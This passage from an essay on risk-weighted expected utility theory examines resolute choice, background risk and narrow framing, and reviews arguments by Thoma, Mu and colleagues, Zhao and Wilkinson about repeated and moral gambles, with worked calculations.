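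The timing of results also matters to a resolute person, because she can make later choices depend on earlier results. Thoma mentions plans in which the colleague stops if his wealth falls too low, and expects him to accept most of the bets anyway. With the two $250 bets, however, the best plan is to stop after a win and continue after a loss. This plan is worth $21.88, compared with $18.75 for accepting both bets regardless. After a loss, the second bet could improve her worst outcomes, which have the most weight in her decision.

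### Two ways to resist the conclusion

Buchak's defenders can reject the third premise and let people decide how far ahead to plan. A resolute colleague could then reasonably refuse each bet when considering them one at a time, or accept all hundred when considering them together.

Thoma replies that REU theory would then permit almost any behaviour. Someone with r(p) = p¹·⁶ refuses Samuelson's bets when considering them one at a time, while someone with the much more cautious r(p) = p¹⁰ accepts them when considering a hundred together. Buchak intended the risk function to represent a stable trait, but in this example the more cautious person takes more risks.

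Her defenders can also relax the second premise, so that people may be resolute on some occasions and not others. Thoma accepts that a person can avoid wasting money without being resolute. The colleague can decline to pay anyone to bind him, and then accept all, some or none of the bets. But then the same utilities, probabilities and risk function are again compatible with many different patterns of choice.

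Thoma's reply is less convincing as an objection to using REU theory to explain behaviour. She allows that a person might consistently look a certain distance ahead. That habit and the risk function could then together explain that person's choices. The economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler already explain people's reluctance to own stocks in a similar way, by combining a strong dislike of losses with narrow framing, the tendency to judge each gamble separately from other risks.

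The reply works better against REU theory when the theory is used as a guide to what someone should do. If she is unsure whether to accept a bet, the theory may favour refusing it when she plans for one bet but accepting it when she plans for a hundred. Knowing her risk function doesn't help her choose between these plans, and a theory that permits both doesn't settle whether she should accept the bet.

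### One driver or a whole fleet

A similar question arises when one person makes a decision for many others. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) describes a self-driving car approaching someone who is stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average, but Thoma thinks many drivers would reasonably stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. In REU theory, staying in lane for that reason requires extreme caution, since a risk function of the form pˣ would need an x of about 480.

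The car's designer is choosing for a whole fleet. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200 on average and has only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. Thoma argues that staying in lane would be unreasonable from the designer's perspective.

She doesn't think either perspective is always the right one. Cars that copy cautious drivers will almost certainly kill more people overall, but cars that minimise average deaths will sometimes take risks their owners would have refused. Owners may feel responsible for the results.

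## A single choice made amid unrelated risks

Someone who gets Samuelson's bet only once has no series in which wins and losses can cancel out. But she may also own shares, run a business or have a roof that might not last the winter. Economists call this background risk, uncertainty about her life or wealth that is present whichever option she chooses. It can change an REU maximiser's choice much as further bets do. The argument doesn't depend on resolute choice, because she has these risks anyway and needs no plan for them.

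### How background risk makes a small bet acceptable

Suppose she values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p², so that one bet of $200 against $100 is worth −$25 by itself. Let the rest of her wealth follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, independent of the coin. The bet adds $50 to her average wealth, but it also increases the deduction for spread. We can calculate that increase from the average gap between two independent draws:

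| σ of the rest of her wealth | Increase in the deduction | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $75.00 | −$25.00 |
| $50 | $60.90 | −$10.90 |
| $90 | $49.81 | $0.19 |
| $200 | $29.06 | $20.94 |
| $1,000 | $6.32 | $43.68 |

She accepts once σ reaches about $89, which is very little uncertainty for anyone with a job or savings. With no background risk, the worse of two draws is a loss three times out of four. If the rest of her wealth can vary by thousands of dollars, that variation nearly always determines which draw is worse, so she wins the coin toss in almost half of the worse draws.

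There is a simple rule for small gambles. Variances of independent risks add up, so a gamble with variance v raises the standard deviation of her wealth from σ to √(σ² + v), which is roughly σ + v/(2σ) when v is small. The deduction for a normal curve is its standard deviation divided by √π, so the gamble costs her about:

v/(2√π σ)

Samuelson's bet has a variance of 22,500, so with σ = $1,000 the rule gives a cost of $6.35, close to the exact $6.32.

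The deduction for risk depends on the variance, so doubling the stakes quadruples it, while the average gain only doubles. She therefore still refuses large gambles. With σ = $1,000, she accepts bets of this shape only up to a possible loss of about $1,120 and a possible win of $2,240. In the Allais gambles with σ = 0.2, the prizes are several times larger than the background spread, so her life's other uncertainties removed only part of the extra deduction for B.

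The rule also requires the gamble to be independent of her other risks. A gamble that tends to pay off when she is doing well is worth less to her. When σ is large, she refuses a bet with Samuelson's average and variance if its correlation with the rest of her wealth is about 0.6 or higher. A gamble that pays off when she is doing badly works as insurance, and she may pay more for it than its average payout.

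### Accepting a bet whatever one's attitude to risk

In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024) use first-order stochastic dominance to prove a result that doesn't depend on r(p) = p². One gamble dominates another if, for every amount of money, it gives at least as high a chance of ending up with that amount or more. REU maximisers never prefer the dominated gamble, whatever their risk function, because r never decreases as probabilities rise.

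Accepting a bet that can lose money can dominate refusing it only if the person also faces other risks. Suppose she is offered an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10. Losing takes her below a given level of wealth, say $50,000, if she would otherwise have been less than $10 above it. Winning takes her to at least $50,000 if she would otherwise have been up to $11 short. So accepting raises her chance of having at least $50,000 unless wealth just above that level is noticeably more likely than wealth just below it. Accepting dominates refusing if it raises her chance of reaching every level of wealth in this way.

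The theorem compares the riskiness of the bet, R, with the size of the background risk, S. The economists Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano devised the measure R. If X is what the bet pays, R is the number that makes the average of e^(−X/R) equal to 1. For the $11/$10 bet, R is about $110. S is 1 divided by the fastest proportional rate, per dollar, at which the probability density of wealth rises. If the bet has a positive average payoff and R is no greater than S, accepting it dominates refusing it.

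S is above zero only if the probability density of wealth falls no faster than an exponential curve as wealth gets lower. The Laplace curve, made of two exponential curves back to back, and the logistic curve, which looks like a normal curve with heavier tails, both meet this condition. The table gives the standard deviations large enough for each bet. The Laplace and logistic figures for the $11/$10 and $550/$500 bets come from Mu and colleagues, and we calculated the others.

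| Bet (win/lose) | Laplace, any attitude to risk | Logistic, any attitude to risk | Normal, REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11/$10 | $156 | $200 | $62 |
| $200/$100 | $294 | $377 | $89 |
| $550/$500 | $7,784 | $9,983 | about $3,100 |

The normal distribution doesn't meet the tail condition. As Mu and colleagues noted in a 2021 draft, thin-tailed background risk can't make everyone who prefers more money accept a given bet, because someone cautious enough will still refuse. But that person may have to be absurdly cautious. With normal background risk and σ = $1,000, someone with a risk function of the form pˣ refuses Samuelson's bet only if x is above 100,000.

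The tail condition is also unnecessary if something such as bankruptcy law stops wealth from falling below a certain level. If wealth is normal with an average of $100,000 and can't fall below zero, a standard deviation of $3,318 is enough for the $11/$10 bet and $23,525 for the $550/$500 bet.

### Why people refuse these bets

People often refuse such bets. In a survey that Mu and colleagues cite, 71% of a US bank's clients turned down a hypothetical bet to win $550 or lose $500, although their median wealth was over $10 million. Even a $100,000 investment in a stock-market index fund has a standard deviation of about $15,000 over a year. So either these clients would turn down a better distribution of total wealth, or they considered the bet separately from their other risks.

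Barberis, Huang and Thaler, in *Individual Preferences, Monetary Gambles, and the Equity Premium*, argue for the second explanation, narrow framing. They compared a wide range of utility functions with evidence on how people respond to small and large bets, and only the functions with narrow framing fitted it easily.

Zheng and Zhou (2025), in *Too risky to hedge*, studied how strong this tendency is in different people. In their experiment in Toulouse, 176 people, mostly students, each made 228 choices about buying lottery tickets at different prices. In one task, they had no other risk. In the others, they already had a risk that the ticket would cancel exactly. For example, someone with a 30% chance of winning €10 could buy a ticket that paid €10 in the other 70% of cases, so she was sure to get €10.

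A risk-averse person who considers both risks together should pay more than the ticket's average payout of €7. On average, men were willing to pay €4.82 and women €4.96. People who were more cautious in the task without other risks also offered about €1.30 less for tickets that insured a possible gain. If they had recognised the tickets as insurance, they should have offered more.

Zheng and Zhou then estimated how narrowly each person framed the choices, on a scale from 0 for combining the risks completely to 1 for ignoring the existing risk. They put 28.4% of people at 0, 29.6% at 1 and 42% in between. These shares depend partly on their use of prospect theory, in which losses count for more than equal gains. The tickets also cancelled a risk instead of adding an unrelated one, so the experiment doesn't directly test the $550/$500 bet. But the instructions explained that the tickets removed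 the existing risk, and participants had to answer a question about this before they began. People who still overlooked that connection seem unlikely to consider unrelated risks, such as those to their pension, when offered a coin toss.

Zheng and Zhou also describe a study by Guiso (2015) that comes closer to Samuelson's bet. Guiso asked people whether they would accept a hypothetical coin toss in which they would either win €180 or lose €100. People he had prompted to think about the uncertainty in their earnings were significantly less likely to refuse.

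All this makes it harder to use people's refusals of small bets as support for REU theory. The theory can explain such a refusal if the bet is the only risk, but Buchak applies it to final outcomes. Someone who ignores her other risks when she evaluates a bet isn't following the theory as Buchak states it, even if a risk function fits her choices.

### Zhao's argument about moral choices

Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, makes a similar argument about decisions that affect other people. In one example, a disease has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50% chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody, while the other is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the second. If r(p) = p² and every life counts equally, the second also ranks higher under REU theory, because the first has a risk-weighted value of only 250 lives.

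If disease-control agencies faced this choice 100 times, with independent results, always taking the risky response would do better than always taking the safe one in 97.2% of cases. Zhao generalises this to long series of different choices. Suppose that one option in each choice has a higher average moral value, that the risks are independent, and that no single choice outweighs all the others. He argues that everyone who isn't extraordinarily risk-averse would then prefer to take the option with the higher average every time.

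For EU maximisers, he relies on Ross's result about long series of favourable gambles, which holds if their utility doesn't fall exponentially fast as outcomes get worse. He expects the same of REU maximisers but doesn't prove it.

Preferring a series doesn't settle what to do in a single case, so Zhao offers two principles to connect them. The first is resolute choice over a person's whole life. The second is a form of rule consequentialism, under which people should follow the rule that would give the best prospects if everyone followed it. The second can apply even to an official who makes only one such decision in her life, because other officials face similar ones.

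That official might object that she can't control what the others do. Zhao replies that she would be making an exception for herself for no reason that the others don't share. This reply may persuade her if she sees morality as a set of rules for equals. But it gives her no reason to take more risks with her own money, where background risk is the better argument.

Zhao accepts that the argument from resolute choice doesn't apply to people who have few decisions left or who face a choice whose stakes far outweigh those of all their others. He still thinks it applies to almost every decision for almost everyone.

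### Wilkinson's reply

Wilkinson thinks the exceptions matter more than that, and illustrates them with a choice between two charities. For $50, a donor can pay for surgery that is certain to cure one person of blindness, or support lobbying that has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. The lobbying cures 1.01 people on average, so it is better according to expected value theory. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is 0.01² × 101 = 0.0101, compared with 1 for the surgery.

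He first proves a version of Buchak's repetition theorem for choices between two options. If the donor repeats the choice often enough, she will prefer the lobbying under any continuous risk function, because its expected value is strictly higher. He offers a similar theorem for EU maximisers whose aversion to a risk of fixed size strictly rises or falls with wealth. That condition is too weak, because their aversion could keep falling without ever dropping below the level at which they refuse the gamble, a problem Zhao's condition avoids.

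The lobbying may have to be repeated a very large number of times before REU favors it. In the manuscript, Wilkinson gives 11 repetitions as enough when r(p) = p², but the REU formula gives a far larger number. Eleven donations to lobbying have an REU of about 1.1 cures, compared with a certain 11 from surgery. After n donations, the lobbying's average advantage is 0.01n cures, while the deduction for spread is about 5.67√n, so lobbying has the higher REU only after about 321,000 donations, which would cost $16 million. The manuscript also values 10,000 donations to lobbying at about 10,100 cures, but that is their expected value. Their REU is about 9,530, less than the certain 10,000 from surgery.

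This correction strengthens Wilkinson's conclusion, because even a moderately cautious donor could give every day for centuries and still prefer surgery each time. His own figures for EU maximisers are much lower. They prefer the lobbying after 2,540 repetitions if utility is the square root of the number of cures, and after about 5,060 if it is logarithmic.

But the example also assumes, for simplicity, that nothing else of value is at stake. Suppose the donor cares about how many people are cured in total, whoever pays, and that the number cured by other means is uncertain and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2,850. By the rule for small gambles, she should then choose the lobbying even if she donates only once. She can keep her preference for surgery if she cares only about the cures that result from her own donations. The choice between the charities therefore depends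 on what she counts in the outcome as well as on her risk function.

Wilkinson's second theorem concerns a choice that comes up only once and is followed by many different gambles. He shows that REU maximisers will prefer the option with the higher expected value if enough of these gambles follow. As the manuscript states it, each later gamble must have some variance, and those variances must have an upper limit.

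The theorem also needs the total variance of the later gambles to grow without limit. Suppose the donor's choice is followed by coin tosses that cure one person more or fewer, then half as many, then a quarter, and so on. (Fractions of a cure could stand for small improvements in sight.) However many tosses follow, together they never add or remove more than two cures. With r(p) = p², surgery stays ahead of lobbying by about 0.98. This problem doesn't arise if the payoffs have a fixed maximum size and the total variance grows without limit.

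Wilkinson argues that REU theory remains a real alternative because it still differs from expected value theory in several kinds of case. When two options have the same expected value, a risk-averse person always prefers the safer one, however often she repeats the choice. This difference is modest, since expected value theory permits either option. With a lot of background risk, even a slight advantage in expected value can outweigh her preference for safety.

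He also points out that for any fixed number of repetitions, some risk function is cautious enough to disagree. Defenders of REU theory could therefore say that people who seem mildly cautious in everyday life have more extreme risk functions than one would guess from a single choice. This reply works if a person's other risks have a definite worst case, but not for small bets with the heavy-tailed background risks that Mu and colleagues describe, because accepting those bets is better under every risk function.

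Wilkinson's case is stronger when the stakes are high. Suppose someone will later face 10,000 independent coin tosses, each of which cures either two people or nobody. Together, the tosses have a standard deviation of 100 cures. With r(p) = p², she will accept an even chance of curing 224 more people or 112 fewer, but refuse larger gambles with the same two-to-one ratio. Wilkinson's real examples include Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and Norman Borlaug's decision to develop new kinds of wheat. He argues that a moral theory most needs to be right about such decisions, so it doesn't matter much if two theories agree about nearly everything else.

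Without resolute choice, more disagreements with expected value theory arise near the end of life. A sophisticated chooser may still follow expected value theory early on, because her future choices act as background risk. When she makes her last choice, none of those risks remain. Wilkinson suggests that an elderly philanthropist deciding where to leave a fortune may therefore choose the safer charity. But if she cares about what happens after her death, she still faces uncertainty about the future of the people she wants to help.
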